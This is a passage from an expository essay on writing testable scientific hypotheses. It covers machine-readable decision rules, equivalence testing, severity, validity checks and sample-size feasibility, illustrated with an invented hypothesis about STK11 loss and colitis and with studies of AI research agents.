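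Liu then added one sentence telling three of the agents to announce success only if they would reject the absence of predictability at the 5% level, counting every model they had tried. False alarms fell to between 0% and 3%, but the agents also missed more real effects. When a weak predictor existed, Claude Opus 5.5 found it in 45% of datasets instead of 74%, Terra in 15% instead of 71%, and GPT-6.1 Sol in 6% instead of 59%. A conventional test with a 1% false alarm rate would have found it in about 25%, so Terra and Sol seem to have applied the rule too cautiously. The sentence gave them a threshold without specifying a test, and they couldn't choose "inconclusive" as a verdict. Liu suggests that agents could instead hand over their forecasts and let a fixed rule decide, using data the agents have never seen.

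### A test that a computer can mark

Lakens and DeBruine (2021), in *Improving Transparency, Falsifiability, and Rigor by Making Hypothesis Tests Machine-Readable*, propose writing a hypothesis test so precisely that a computer can work out the verdict. A program can't do anything with "a trend in the right direction", so the researcher has to decide what would count. The test has four parts:

- Analysis: the exact statistical test, with its data and settings.
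- Result: the number to take from the analysis, such as the lower end of a confidence interval.
- Criterion: a comparison of that number with a fixed value, which is either true or false.
- Evaluation rule: a logical formula that combines the criteria into a verdict.

Each hypothesis gets one evaluation rule for support and another for refutation. If neither formula comes out true, the result is inconclusive.

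Their example is an experiment by DeBruine in which 24 people played a game for money with partners whose faces they saw in photographs. Some faces were blended with the player's own and others with a stranger's. DeBruine predicted that people would be more generous towards partners who looked like them. The experiment measured generosity by how often players trusted a partner to share the money and by how often they shared it fairly when a partner had trusted them. Players trusted lookalikes more but didn't share with them more. This result confirms the prediction only if one measure is enough.

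The machine-readable version counts the claim as supported if either measure supports it. It sets the smallest effect size of interest at 0.2 moves per player, on a scale of zero to three moves. It uses 97.5% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95% because two measures give two chances of a fluke. The interval for the difference between lookalikes and others runs from 0.02 to 0.98 for trust and from −0.51 to 0.43 for sharing, or reciprocation.

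| Criterion | Comparison | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, lower end above 0 | 0.02 > 0 | Yes |
| Trust, upper end above 0.2 | 0.98 > 0.2 | Yes |
| Reciprocation, lower end above 0 | −0.51 > 0 | No |
| Reciprocation, upper end above 0.2 | 0.43 > 0.2 | Yes |

With *T* for trust and *R* for reciprocation, the evaluation rules are

$$\text{supported} = (T_{lo} \wedge T_{hi}) \vee (R_{lo} \wedge R_{hi}), \qquad \text{refuted} = \neg T_{hi} \wedge \neg R_{hi},$$

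where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". Both trust criteria hold, so the first formula is true. The second is false because neither upper end is below 0.2. The prediction therefore counts as supported, and Scienceverse, the prototype software that accompanies the proposal, gives the same verdict.

Small changes to the rule would change that verdict. If the prediction had to hold for both measures, the result would be inconclusive. Scienceverse's *Machine-Readable Structure Demo* uses the same formulas with 99% intervals, which would also make the result inconclusive, since the trust interval would run from about −0.06 to 1.06. Scienceverse's *Kinship and Prosocial Behaviour Preregistration* describes itself as a reanalysis of an experiment DeBruine ran in 2002. The example shows how the format works, but the choice of "or" and 97.5% can't count as a prediction because the results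 were already known.

Evaluation rules can also be much stricter. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 27 criteria for support, all of which had to hold in two versions of the analysis and at both stages of the trial, for a total of 108 checks. Such a rule makes false support very unlikely, but a true theory could easily fail it too. If each check had an independent 98% chance of passing, all 108 would pass only about 11% of the time. The trial's verdict was "not supported" at both stages, which under such a strict rule falls far short of showing that the theory was refuted.

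### Refuting a claimed effect

A result that isn't significant doesn't by itself refute H1, though many researchers treat it as a refutation. A study of ten patients will almost never find a significant difference in colitis, whether or not H1 is true. And no study can show that an effect is exactly zero, because the confidence interval always has some width.

Equivalence testing avoids this problem by testing whether the effect is too small to matter. In the usual procedure, which PsyTeachR's *Equivalence Testing* describes, the researcher sets a lower and an upper limit at the smallest effect size of interest, then runs one test of whether the effect is significantly above the lower limit and another of whether it is significantly below the upper limit. If both tests are significant, the researcher concludes that any effect is negligible. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking whether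 the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits.

A claim that something rises fails if the upper limit of the interval estimate is below the smallest rise that would matter, regardless of whether the true effect is a tiny rise, zero or a fall. *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* presents a method that distinguishes between effects that are meaningfully negative, meaningfully positive or close enough to zero to ignore.

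Lakens, in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, describes a stricter way to support a claim, called the minimum effect test. A result counts as support only if it rules out all effects too small to be meaningful. In the facial resemblance example, the lower end of the trust interval would have to be above 0.2. It is 0.02, so the verdict under this test would be inconclusive.

Whoever sets the smallest effect size of interest can therefore make a claim nearly impossible to refute by choosing a very small value. If a model enters a rate ratio of 1.01 for H1, meaning that a 1% rise would matter, even a study that found exactly equal rates would need about 78,000 cases of severe colitis in each group to rule out a rise that small. It would need only 47 per group if the threshold were 1.5. The template should require a reason for the chosen value, such as that a rise of that size would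 lead doctors to monitor these patients more closely.

Testing for an effect and judging its size can be separate steps. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested whether language models respond to stated scoring rules, and set bands for practical effect size before the main run. One prediction was that models would decline to answer more often under a stricter rule. The difference was −0.008, with an interval of −0.012 to −0.004, which would have been significant in a two-sided test. But it was tiny and in the wrong direction, and it counted as a "clear no" under the bands.

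### A three-way rule for H1

The last missing piece for H1 is a threshold. The expected ratio was 1.5 to 3, an assumption made for illustration, so 1.5 can serve as the smallest effect size of interest:

- Supported: the 95% interval for the rate ratio lies entirely above 1, and its upper end is at least 1.5.
- Refuted: the upper end of the interval is below 1.5.
- Inconclusive: anything else.

If *a* and *b* are the numbers of cases with and without STK11 loss, and *R* is the ratio of the two rates, the approximate interval is

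$$R \times e^{\pm 1.96\sqrt{1/a + 1/b}}.$$

All the results in this table are invented. A patient-month is one patient followed for one month, and all the patients take the same drug.

| Invented study | With STK11 loss | Without STK11 loss | Ratio and 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 cases in 8,000 patient-months | 60 cases in 24,000 | 2.00 (1.34 to 2.98) | Supported |
| B | 40 cases in 8,000 | 120 cases in 24,000 | 1.00 (0.70 to 1.43) | Refuted |
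| C | 6 cases in 800 | 12 cases in 2,400 | 1.50 (0.56 to 4.00) | Inconclusive |
| D | 300 cases in 60,000 | 480 cases in 120,000 | 1.25 (1.08 to 1.44) | Refuted |

Studies B and C both have non-significant results, but only B has enough cases to rule out a ratio of 1.5. The hospital result at the start of this section (a ratio of 1.3, with an interval of 0.8 to 2.1) is inconclusive, like C's.

Study D found a significant increase in the predicted direction, but it refutes H1 because the increase was only about a quarter, and H1 claims that STK11 loss raises the rate by at least half. The smaller increase may still interest biologists, who can propose it as a new hypothesis. An interval of 0.3 to 0.8 would also refute H1 and would suggest that STK11 loss protects the bowel, which somebody should then test.

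Under this rule, about 2.5% of studies will wrongly support H1 if STK11 loss has no effect, and at most about 2.5% will wrongly refute it if the true ratio is 1.5 or more. These figures apply if the groups are comparable and the measurements are sound.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EvalRx*, use the same three verdicts for hypotheses that an AI agent writes about why other AI models make mistakes. Each hypothesis takes the form

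$$h_k = (c_k, p_k, a_k, t_k, q_k),$$

with a claim, a rule for which cases it covers, an expected direction, a test with a minimum effect, and the grade of evidence required. The system freezes these entries before it runs the test. In one case study, on a small model's errors in audio questions, it refuted one hypothesis and found two inconclusive. A repair inspired by the inconclusive ones still raised the model's accuracy from 43.0% to 60.2%. The team reported the improvement without claiming to know why it worked, which would have been harder to do if every hypothesis had to end up as true or false.

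EvalRx's rule for refutation is looser than its rule for support. Support requires an effect in the right direction and of at least the minimum size, a correction for multiple tests, and compliance with the task's protocol. Refutation requires only that the evidence "contradicts the prediction", with no numerical threshold. In these experiments, the system also tested the hypotheses on the same cases that had suggested them, so a "supported" verdict is weaker evidence than it would be on new data.

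Some claims can't be reduced to an interval, but a written rule can work instead. The *Journal of Consumer Research* (2026) accepts some studies based on their plans, and its guidelines require authors to commit to specific interpretations in advance and to set out the different conclusions they could draw, perhaps in a flow chart. The design table in PPLS Open Research's *OpenResearch RegisteredReports* has a column for the interpretation of each possible outcome. A language model could easily fill that column with entries such as "a weak effect would suggest that the mechanism is more complex". Such an entry should fail because it means no result would count against the claim.

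### The Falsification Assessment Form

People can also look for missing decision rules with a checklist. Höfler, Kräplin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluate What Is Claimed to Be Confirmed*, introduce the Falsification Assessment Form, which has 11 items in five domains:

| Domain | What the user looks for |
|---|---|
| Content of the hypothesis | Unclear meaning, or unclear conditions under which it holds |
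| Data processing | Undisclosed choices about measurements, cut-offs and exclusions |
| Analysis and interpretation | Which results would have led to the opposite conclusion, how several tests combine into one verdict, and whether the claim goes beyond what the study tested |
| Alternative explanations | Other reasons for the finding if the hypothesis is false |
| Transparency measures | Preregistration, open data, open code and similar steps |

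The form lists possible problems but gives no score, because the team thinks the importance of each problem depends on the study. It is for claims reported as confirmed. H1 is still a proposal, so the form doesn't apply to it yet, but someone planning a test of H1 could use the form to find gaps in the design.

The team invited 85 psychologists, 27 people in other disciplines and 13 groups to comment on a draft of the form. The 19 responses ranged from full support to complete disagreement. Eight respondents found the form too long or complex, and only five confirmed that they had filled it in before commenting. The team then cut the analysis domain from 13 items to six and clarified the wording of the rest. This process probably made the form easier to use, but it didn't test whether the form catches problems that reviewers would otherwise miss.

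Five of the people who wrote the form also tried it on a published claim, based on a survey of 95,545 Chinese students, that school bullying "results in poor psychological conditions". They agreed on most of the yes-or-no items, but disagreed about whether the hypothesis made a clear prediction and whether the paper's conclusions went beyond its results. This was because they had different views on which population the claim covered and whether "results in" meant that bullying was the cause. Höfler and colleagues accept such disagreement, since more raters find more potential problems. The disagreement would matter more if a template used these items to accept or reject hypotheses, because the same hypothesis could pass with one rater and fail with another. Raters who didn't help to write the form might disagree more.

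H1 has the same ambiguity about causes. Its wording, that patients with STK11 loss "face" a higher risk, could mean that the mutation causes colitis or only that it marks patients who are likely to get it. A doctor deciding whom to monitor may need only the second claim. The three-way rule applies to both claims in the same way, but different evidence would refute them.

### Whether the test could expose a false claim

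Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research. They argue that systems which check testability tend to check surface form, such as whether a hypothesis is specific, falsifiable in principle and tied to something measurable, but rarely check whether the experiment could expose the claim if it were false. For example, an agent might change its method, its dataset and a setting all at once, see a better score and credit the method. The hypothesis "this method improves the score" is testable, but this experiment can't show which of the three changes raised the score.

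Ding and colleagues also cite a study in which models given only a topic and a research question proposed hypotheses that drifted away from the eventual finding. The hypotheses came closer only as the models learned more about the experiment. Ding and colleagues conclude that agents often don't know which design would separate a hypothesis from its rivals until someone gives them much of it. Their survey doesn't count how many systems check only surface form, so its claim about what systems "tend" to do is a judgment from reading the literature.

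H1 shows that the problem is real, even with every field filled in. Suppose that STK11 loss does nothing to the bowel, but that mutations in KEAP1, which often accompany it, triple the rate of severe colitis. If 60% of patients with STK11 loss have a KEAP1 mutation, compared with 15% of the others, the rate ratio for STK11 loss will be

$$\frac{0.40 + 0.60 \times 3}{0.85 + 0.15 \times 3} = \frac{2.20}{1.30} \approx 1.7.$$

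A large enough study would support H1 nearly every time. If H1 is a claim about what causes colitis, the support would be false.

According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would probably have exposed the claim had it been false. Höfler and colleagues define severity as the probability that a false hypothesis turns out to be false. With one unbiased test at the 5% level, a significant result has a severity of 95%. If a significant result in any one of five independent tests would have been enough, the severity falls to 0.95⁵, or about 77%. Real studies have biases that are hard to quantify, so their severity is rarely known. The test in the KEAP1 example has an acceptable significance level but almost no severity against the possibility that KEAP1 is responsible.

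A rule can also allow refutation in principle but make it very unlikely in practice. In the facial resemblance experiment, refutation required the upper ends of both intervals to fall below 0.2. With only 24 players, each interval extends almost 0.5 either side of the average, so players would have had to favour strangers' faces by nearly 0.3 moves on both measures. If resemblance had no effect and the two measures were independent, this would happen less than 1% of the time. False support would also be rare, so about 97% of such experiments would be inconclusive. The main remedy is to recruit more players, which increases statistical power.

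Whether a study can refute a claim also depends on which cases it covers. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), a benchmark in which language models try to discover a hidden rule, classifies each test by whether it fits the model's hypothesis and whether it fits the true rule. Suppose the hidden rule is "rising numbers" and a player's hypothesis is "numbers that go up by two". If the player tries 4, 6, 8 and then 10, 12, 14, the answer will be "yes" both times. Only a sequence that breaks the hypothesis, such as 1, 2, 3, can show that it is too narrow. H1 could be too narrow in the same way, because it is limited to patients with a KRAS mutation. If STK11 loss raises the risk of colitis in all lung cancer patients, every study of KRAS-mutated patients will support H1, and none will reveal that the KRAS mutation is irrelevant.

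A template can answer part of this objection. Ding and colleagues complain that agents don't identify the comparison and the null result that would settle a claim, and a template can require both. It can also have a field for the strongest rival explanation and a result that would distinguish it from the claim. For H1, the entry could be that if KEAP1 is responsible, STK11 loss will make no difference among patients whose KEAP1 is normal. The decision rule would then require the ratio to pass in those patients as well. A program can check that the field is filled in, but someone who knows the biology has to judge whether a stronger rival is missing.

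Finding the fault after the study is harder. Ding and colleagues report that AI judges do little better than chance when they read the record of an agent's work to find the step responsible for a result. Rerunning the work with one step changed is much more reliable. A template for machine-learning hypotheses could require such reruns, but researchers can't treat the same lung cancer patients again with one gene changed.

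### When the measurement is to blame

No study tests a hypothesis on its own. It also relies on auxiliary assumptions, such as that the sequencing was accurate and that the hospital's records capture colitis. In logical form, if the hypothesis *H* and the assumptions *A*₁ and *A*₂ together imply an observation *O*, then

$$\neg O \Rightarrow \neg H \vee \neg A_1 \vee \neg A_2.$$

If the prediction fails, at least one of the three is false, but logic alone can't determine which, so somebody who wants to keep H1 can always blame the records.

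They would sometimes be right, because a language model that raises as many false alarms as the one described earlier would make a true doubling of the risk look like an increase of less than a quarter. A large study using such a model would refute H1 even though H1 was true.

Interacting Minds' *Registered Reports* offers a way to judge whether a test is vulnerable to this. Its example is the prediction that reading a passage about free will makes people give more hot sauce to someone who dislikes it. This assumes that the passage changes what readers believe about free will. If the prediction fails and a critic could just as plausibly blame the passage as the theory, the test is a poor one. The remedy is to measure the readers' beliefs as well. If their beliefs changed but the amount of hot sauce didn't, the failure can no longer be blamed on the passage.

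Researchers call this an outcome-neutral check because its result doesn't depend on whether the main hypothesis is true. PCI Registered Reports, which reviews study plans before the results are known, asks authors to include such checks where they can. In an observational study, researchers might check that they can reproduce an established fact with the same data. PCI's favourite example is a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth. If the instruments had found none, then finding none on another planet would have been very weak evidence that it was lifeless.

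Severe colitis is known to be about ten times as common among patients who take both types of checkpoint inhibitor (9.4%) as among those who take only a PD-1 or PD-L1 drug (0.9%), so the study of H1 can use this difference to check its endpoint. If the hospital's records don't show the difference, the endpoint isn't working and the study can't count against H1. But the check needs a minimum size for the difference. The language model with too many false alarms would produce rates of about 14% and 7%, which would pass a check that required only a higher rate on both drugs but fail one that required at least a fivefold difference.

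The template therefore needs a fourth outcome, "not a valid test", and someone should decide whether it applies before looking at the main result. The trial with 27 criteria for support worked this way. It had 13 separate validity checks at each stage, and passed all 13 at one stage and 12 at the other. Its rules treated a failure of execution and a failure of the theory as different outcomes.

Some assumptions are too broad to check this way. Yarkoni (2020), in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, argues that a statistical test bears on a verbal hypothesis only if both refer to roughly the same set of possible observations, and that most tests in psychology fail this condition. For H1, a result from one hospital's patients on pembrolizumab wouldn't automatically apply to patients elsewhere on other drugs. Narrowing the claim in the population field can make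 it match the data, but also makes it less useful.

Nobody can list every assumption in advance, so a defender of H1 can always blame a refuting result on something unlisted, such as a faulty sequencing machine. If the study passed its listed checks, a template can at least require the defender to enter that explanation as a new hypothesis, along with the result that would refute it. H1 then stays refuted until the new hypothesis has passed a test.

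## Judging whether the claim can be tested

The decision rule for H1 is useful only if some study can collect enough cases of severe colitis to avoid an inconclusive result. This is what the template's field for validation feasibility is for. A model could fill the field with a score, such as 7 out of 10, but nobody can check a 7. Answers to narrower questions are easier to check:

- Variables: which named dataset has every variable in the hypothesis, for the same patients?
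- Cases: how many patients does the test need, and how many does the dataset have?
- Method: is there an accepted way to measure the endpoint and analyse the result?
- Cost: how much staff time, laboratory work and computing does the test need?
- Time: how long will it take to collect the data?
- Permission: would an ethics committee and the owners of the data allow the test?

A program can look up the variables in a list of the dataset's fields and count the eligible patients. Cost and time can then mostly be calculated. A person has to judge the method and permission, but a written answer at least gives them something to disagree with.

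Testing a hypothesis often requires variables that the hypothesis doesn't name. H1 names two genes, a type of drug and a side effect, but a test probably also needs each tumour's level of the protein PD-L1. Tumours with both KRAS and STK11 mutations tend to have less PD-L1, according to *Role of the TME in immune checkpoint blockade resistance*. In *Immune-Related Diarrhea and Colitis in Non-small Cell Lung Cancers*, patients whose tumours produced PD-L1 had diarrhoea or colitis more often. A study that didn't account for PD-L1 could miss a real effect of STK11 loss, because the patients with the mutation would start from a lower risk.

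Researchers may be permitted to test one version of a claim but not another. A study of existing records changes nobody's treatment, but a randomised trial of the stronger claim, that STK11 loss makes checkpoint inhibitors more dangerous, would have to withhold the drug from some patients, which is hard to justify if it prolongs life. Data owners also set limits. May and colleagues note that the terms of MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of hospital records, restrict its use with cloud models.

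### Why a model's own score is not enough

In Bao and colleagues' study, language models agreed only weakly with scientists on feasibility, among other qualities. *Before the Action* had a language model grade other models' hypotheses and research plans from 1 to 5 on qualities such as how well the plan supports the claim. In the three scientific fields, 95% to 98% of the grades were 4 or higher, so a template that accepted every hypothesis graded 4 or higher would reject almost none.

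The judge separated the models much more clearly when asked which of two proposals was better. But in biomedicine, its ranking of the models matched the experts' ranking only moderately. The judge and the experts agreed on the order of about three quarters of all pairs of models (a Kendall's tau of 0.53), compared with nearly all pairs in finance. A comparison also can't show whether the better proposal is feasible, since both may need data that nobody has.

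### How many patients H1 needs

The number of patients depends on the risks in the two groups and on the study's power, which is the probability of a significant result if the effect is as large as assumed. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_0(1-p_0)\,]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2},$$

where *n* is the number of patients per group, *p*₁ the risk with STK11 loss and *p*₀ the risk without it. The two *z* values come from the normal distribution. They are 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 for 80% power.

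Suppose the risk of severe colitis is 4% with STK11 loss and 2% without it. The squared sum of the *z* values is about 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.0384 + 0.0196 = 0.058, and the squared difference in risk is 0.0004. The required sample size is therefore 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 patients per group.

Real groups won't be equal, because most patients don't have the mutation. If there are *k* patients without STK11 loss for each patient with it, the number needed with the mutation is

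$$n_1 = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + \dfrac{p_0(1-p_0)}{k}\,\right]}{(p_1 - p_0)^2}.$$

If a quarter of patients have the mutation, *k* is 3, and the study needs about 880 patients with STK11 loss and 2,650 without. The total rises from 2,280 to 3,530. These figures are approximate because the formula compares shares of patients, while H1 is about monthly rates.

Assuming a quarter is reasonable. *Role of the TME in immune checkpoint blockade resistance* gives 25% of KRAS-mutated lung cancers, and *A Critical Review of the Prognostic and Predictive Implications* gives 15% to 32% once the cancer has spread. The assumed risk of 2% is probably too high. *Management of Immune-Related Adverse Events in Patients With Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* cites a meta-analysis that found severe colitis in 0.89% of lung cancer patients on checkpoint inhibitors, and in 3% to 5% when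 doctors added a CTLA-4 drug. *Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor-Associated Colitis* gives 0.1% to 0.6% for PD-1 and PD-L1 drugs.

The table shows how the sample size depends on these rates if STK11 loss doubles the risk. The last row uses a much broader endpoint, diarrhoea or colitis of any severity, which affected 13.8% of patients in *Immune-Related Diarrhea and Colitis in Non-small Cell Lung Cancers*.

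| Endpoint and drugs | Risk without and with STK11 loss | Patients with STK11 loss | Patients without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe colitis, original assumption | 2% and 4% | 880 | 2,650 | 3,530 |
| Severe colitis, meta-analysis | 0.9% and 1.8% | 2,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Severe colitis, lower estimate | 0.3% and 0.6% | 6,070 | 18,210 | 24,280 |
| Severe colitis, with a CTLA-4 drug | 4% and 8% | 420 | 1,270 | 1,690 |
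| Any diarrhoea or colitis | 13.8% and 27.6% | 100 | 300 | 400 |

A computed answer can also be badly wrong. A model that searched for "colitis rate in lung cancer" and found a rate of 13.8% would conclude that 400 patients are enough, when the real number is probably 8,000 or more. But unlike a score, the calculation lets a reader see the 13.8%, look up its source and find that it includes mild diarrhoea. The template should therefore require a source for each rate.

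The usual formula also covers only half of the decision rule, the chance of supporting H1 if it is true. Refuting H1 requires the upper end of the interval for the rate ratio to fall below 1.5. With 3,530 patients and a 2% risk in both groups, only about 31% of studies would refute H1, and about two thirds would be inconclusive. To have an 80% chance of refuting H1 if STK11 loss has no effect, a study needs about 64 cases of severe colitis with the mutation and 191 without. That takes about 12,700 patients at a 2% risk and about 28,000 at 0.9%. If the feasibility field lists only the standard sample size, a study may therefore pass review even though it has little chance of showing that the hypothesis is wrong.

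### What one hospital or a whole country could do

*Immune-Related Diarrhea and Colitis in Non-small Cell Lung Cancers* covers 607 patients with advanced disease who received checkpoint inhibitors over almost nine years. KRAS mutations occur in about 30% of lung adenocarcinomas. Even if all 607 patients had adenocarcinoma, only about 180 would have a KRAS mutation, and about 45 of those would also have STK11 loss. At the meta-analysis rates, the whole group would have about two cases of severe colitis. A hospital treating patients at this pace would need nearly 400 years to reach 8,000 patients with KRAS mutations.

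Larger databases help, but they are still too small to test the claim reliably. *Real-World Treatment Patterns and Clinical Outcomes After First-Line Therapy* used two US databases. One, of electronic health records, had 1,227 patients with the KRAS variant G12C, and the other, which links clinical and genetic data, had 447. Among patients tested for STK11 mutations, 22.2% and 27.3% had them, respectively. *Co-Occurring Genomic Alterations in NSCLC* reports G12C in about 13% of cases and any KRAS mutation in 30%, so the larger database might hold about 2,800 patients with any KRAS mutation. If all of them had taken a checkpoint inhibitor and had a gene test, a study would have about a 35% chance of detecting a doubling from 0.9% to 1.8%.

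A national registry would need about 27,000 sequenced adenocarcinoma patients on checkpoint inhibitors to find 8,000 with a KRAS mutation. A large country probably treats that many within a few years, so the main obstacle is what the registry records rather than the number of patients. May and colleagues point out that cancer registries have fixed lists of variables and often lack details such as exact gene test results, and that even a cancer's stage can take up to six months to appear.

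Staff could fill some of these gaps by reading medical records, and May and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how long this would take. A person took 133.8 minutes to extract 14 variables from 40 letters about imaginary patients, and Gemini took 3.7 minutes with slightly higher accuracy. At those rates, 8,000 patients with one letter each would take a person about 450 hours and Gemini about 12. Both figures are minimums because real patients have many documents, which are often messier than the letters in the experiment.

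A different design can change the answer. In a case-control study, researchers start with patients who developed severe colitis and compare them with similar patients who were still alive and free of it at the same point in treatment. If a quarter of the comparison patients have STK11 loss and it doubles the rate of severe colitis, about 40% of the colitis patients should have it. The first formula then gives about 150 patients per group. Only about 30% of tumours have a KRAS mutation, so hospitals would have to run gene tests on about 1,000 people to find these 300, compared with 27,000 for the registry study.

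This design reduces the number of gene tests but not the number of patients needed. The 150 cases would still have to come from about 13,000 patients with KRAS-mutated cancer, so they would have to be pooled from many hospitals. If every tumour has already been sequenced, the design avoids very few tests. But a model that evaluated only the cohort design would wrongly list thousands of new gene tests as a requirement for testing H1.

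### Putting the limits in the prompt

Before a model proposes anything, researchers can also tell it what they are able to test. Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, asked GPT-4 for new pairs of drugs that would work together against MCF7, a breast cancer cell line that laboratories have used for more than 40 years, without harming MCF10A, a non-cancerous breast cell line. At least one drug in each pair had to be something other than a cancer drug. All the drugs had to be affordable and accessible, and preference went to those approved in the United States.

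With these limits, every proposal was a pair of drugs that the team could buy and test on cells it already had. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, and the team scored each by how much more it did than the stronger of its two drugs alone, so a positive score means that the combination adds something. Three pairs scored 4.83, 3.29 and 2.49, above both positive controls, which were established combinations of breast cancer drugs. The team then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for more pairs. Three of the four new pairs had positive scores.

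The second round looks better than the first partly because the standard was lower. If any positive score counts as a success, the first round had 5 successes out of 12 and the second had 3 out of 4, which is too few tests to show that GPT-4 learned from the results. Beating the positive controls was also fairly easy, because one scored only 1.02 and the other −2.59. GPT-4 had chosen the controls, and Abdel-Rehim and colleagues accept that it may have been wiser to choose them themselves. The best pair, an antifungal drug with a blood pressure drug, wasn't among the three the team retested in the second round.

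This early result from an old model shows that language models could propose drug pairs worth testing, but it is much weaker evidence for the explanations that came with them. GPT-4 predicted that the antifungal, itraconazole, would damage the cancer cells' membranes, but the drug does this in fungi by blocking production of a substance that human cells don't make. For another pair, GPT-4 suggested that cimetidine would help by reducing stomach acid, which isn't present in an experiment on cells in a dish. The experiment could test whether each pair killed cells, but some of the proposed mechanisms couldn't operate in it. A feasibility field should therefore record which part of a hypothesis the available test covers.

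### Starting from the data

Building hypotheses from a dataset's own list of variables also guarantees that the variables exist. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Hypothesis Generation in Childhood Asthma*, did this with NHANES, a US health survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. They used records from 25,839 children aged 6 to 17, of whom 2,928 had asthma, and began with 10,359 variables.

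A program then dropped any variable with fewer than 100 observations or with several records per child. It also dropped yes-or-no variables with fewer than 20 children in either group, and other categorical variables with fewer than 20 children outside the most common category. These simple rules removed about 70% of the candidates before anyone spent time on them, leaving 3,071.

These minimums are no substitute for a sample-size calculation. The hospital with 180 KRAS patients would meet them for STK11, since 45 patients have the mutation and 135 don't, but it would have only about two cases of severe colitis. It would fail a rule that also required 20 cases of the endpoint.

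The system wrote its hypotheses only after a statistical screen had found which variables were associated with asthma. After the researchers removed uninformative and unstable results, 100 variables remained, and the system turned each one into a sentence of the form "Asthma and X are related", with no direction or size. A language model then searched for published support. The researchers reviewed the results and judged 21 variables directly related to asthma, 43 indirectly related and 34 unrelated. The model had misinterpreted the other two. The claims came from the survey data, so that data didn't test them, and the literature search mainly separated familiar associations from unfamiliar ones.

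Some of the sorting is odd. Body mass index counted as directly related to asthma, weight as indirectly related and waist circumference as unrelated. The "unrelated" group also included a variable that records whether the survey team excluded a child from a fitness test because of asthma symptoms. That variable has enough data and is strongly associated with asthma, but a hypothesis about it would be useless. Liu and colleagues reasonably treat the screen as a way to direct experts' attention, but someone still has to judge whether a feasible claim is worth testing.

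### Requiring a plan with each hypothesis

A plan reveals some of these problems before anyone collects data. In the 625 scientific cases of *Before the Action*, the model must base its hypothesis and plan on background text that omits the original study's conclusions. Experts checked 20 of the biomedical cases and judged 95% of the benchmark's own reference plans or supporting evidence sound.

However, the models see only text, with no dataset to consult, and the grading criteria don't score feasibility separately. A plan for H1 that said "compare colitis rates in a large multi-centre cohort with sequenced tumours" could do well, because it is the right study. Nothing in the task would show that the cohort needs 8,000 patients or that no such cohort is available.

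*DiscoveryRSI* ties the plan to actual data by having agents inspect a dataset and the literature, propose a hypothesis with its plan, and revise both together. One proposal, for a database of intensive care patients, concerned people whose blood tests suggested that their kidneys were recovering while they still produced little urine. The plan was to test whether a repeated mismatch predicts death or a return to intensive care within 48 hours of leaving. Successive versions specified the starting time, linked each variable to a field in the database and set a threshold for kidney injury. Human reviewers' ratings of how well the proposal fitted the data rose by two points on a four-point scale. The reviewers judged that two related versions that left out the threshold had fatal flaws.

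The system turns some of these plans into tasks that a computer can run, with specified inputs, required outputs and checks. If a plan needs a laboratory experiment or a measurement that the dataset lacks, the system lists that need as an unmet requirement and keeps the hypothesis.

### Easy claims and important ones

A feasibility field may push models to favour claims that are easy to test over claims that matter. For example, a model could easily make H1 more feasible by changing the endpoint from severe colitis to any diarrhoea or colitis, which would shrink the study from 8,000 patients to 400. But the study would no longer address the question that made H1 interesting, since mild diarrhoea rarely makes a doctor stop a cancer drug.

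*DiscoveryRSI* provides some direct evidence of this trade-off. The team trained a model for two rounds on records of its agents' earlier work, giving more weight to contributions behind well-rated hypotheses. A language model then graded the new hypotheses from 1 to 10:

| Quality | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | 4.00 | 6.20 |
| Feasibility | 4.79 | 5.87 |
| Whether the data can settle the question | 3.73 | 4.99 |
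| Importance | 6.48 | 6.04 |
| Novelty | 4.87 | 4.58 |

The losses are smaller than the gains, and the overall grade, which rose from 4.86 to 5.39, hides them. The grades come from an AI judge that the team has not yet calibrated against independent experts, a serious weakness because such judges rate feasibility poorly. The training also changed many things at once, so the greater emphasis on testable plans may not have caused the drop in importance.

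Human reviewers saw a different pattern when they compared the trained model with GPT-6 Luna. They rated the trained model's hypotheses as more important (3.10 against 2.94 out of 4) and equally novel, but rated Luna's higher for fit with the data. Because the comparison is between two different models, it doesn't show how training affected importance, but it does suggest that the AI judge's grades aren't enough on their own.

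The simplest reply to the objection is to record feasibility without using it as a filter, as *DiscoveryRSI* does with its unmet requirements. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but physicists didn't detect them until 2015. A feasibility filter would have rejected his prediction for most of that time, instead of recording which instrument was missing. Records also become more useful as they accumulate. If 50 hypotheses about side effects all need the same unavailable gene test, a hospital has a good reason to start running it.

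Recording hypotheses doesn't remove the pressure to choose easy studies, because somebody still has to decide what to test. The human reviewers in *DiscoveryRSI* gave each proposal an overall rating for research value before they rated its fit with the data and other details. A template could use the same order, so that a low feasibility rating doesn't influence the judgment of importance. A laboratory could also reserve part of its budget for important claims that need new data. A small team with six months and one dataset can sensibly drop studies it can't run from its own task list, but it should leave the hypotheses on record for others.

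For H1, the field could read as follows:

| Question | Entry for H1 |
|---|---|
| Variables | Two US databases have KRAS and STK11 results; someone must check whether they also have PD-L1 and the grade of colitis |
| Cases | About 8,000 patients to detect a doubling from 0.9%, and 28,000 for a good chance of refuting H1 if there is no effect; the larger database has about 2,800 |
| Method | Cohort study, or case-control study with cases from many hospitals |
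| Cost | At least 450 hours if staff extract the data by hand, plus any missing gene tests |
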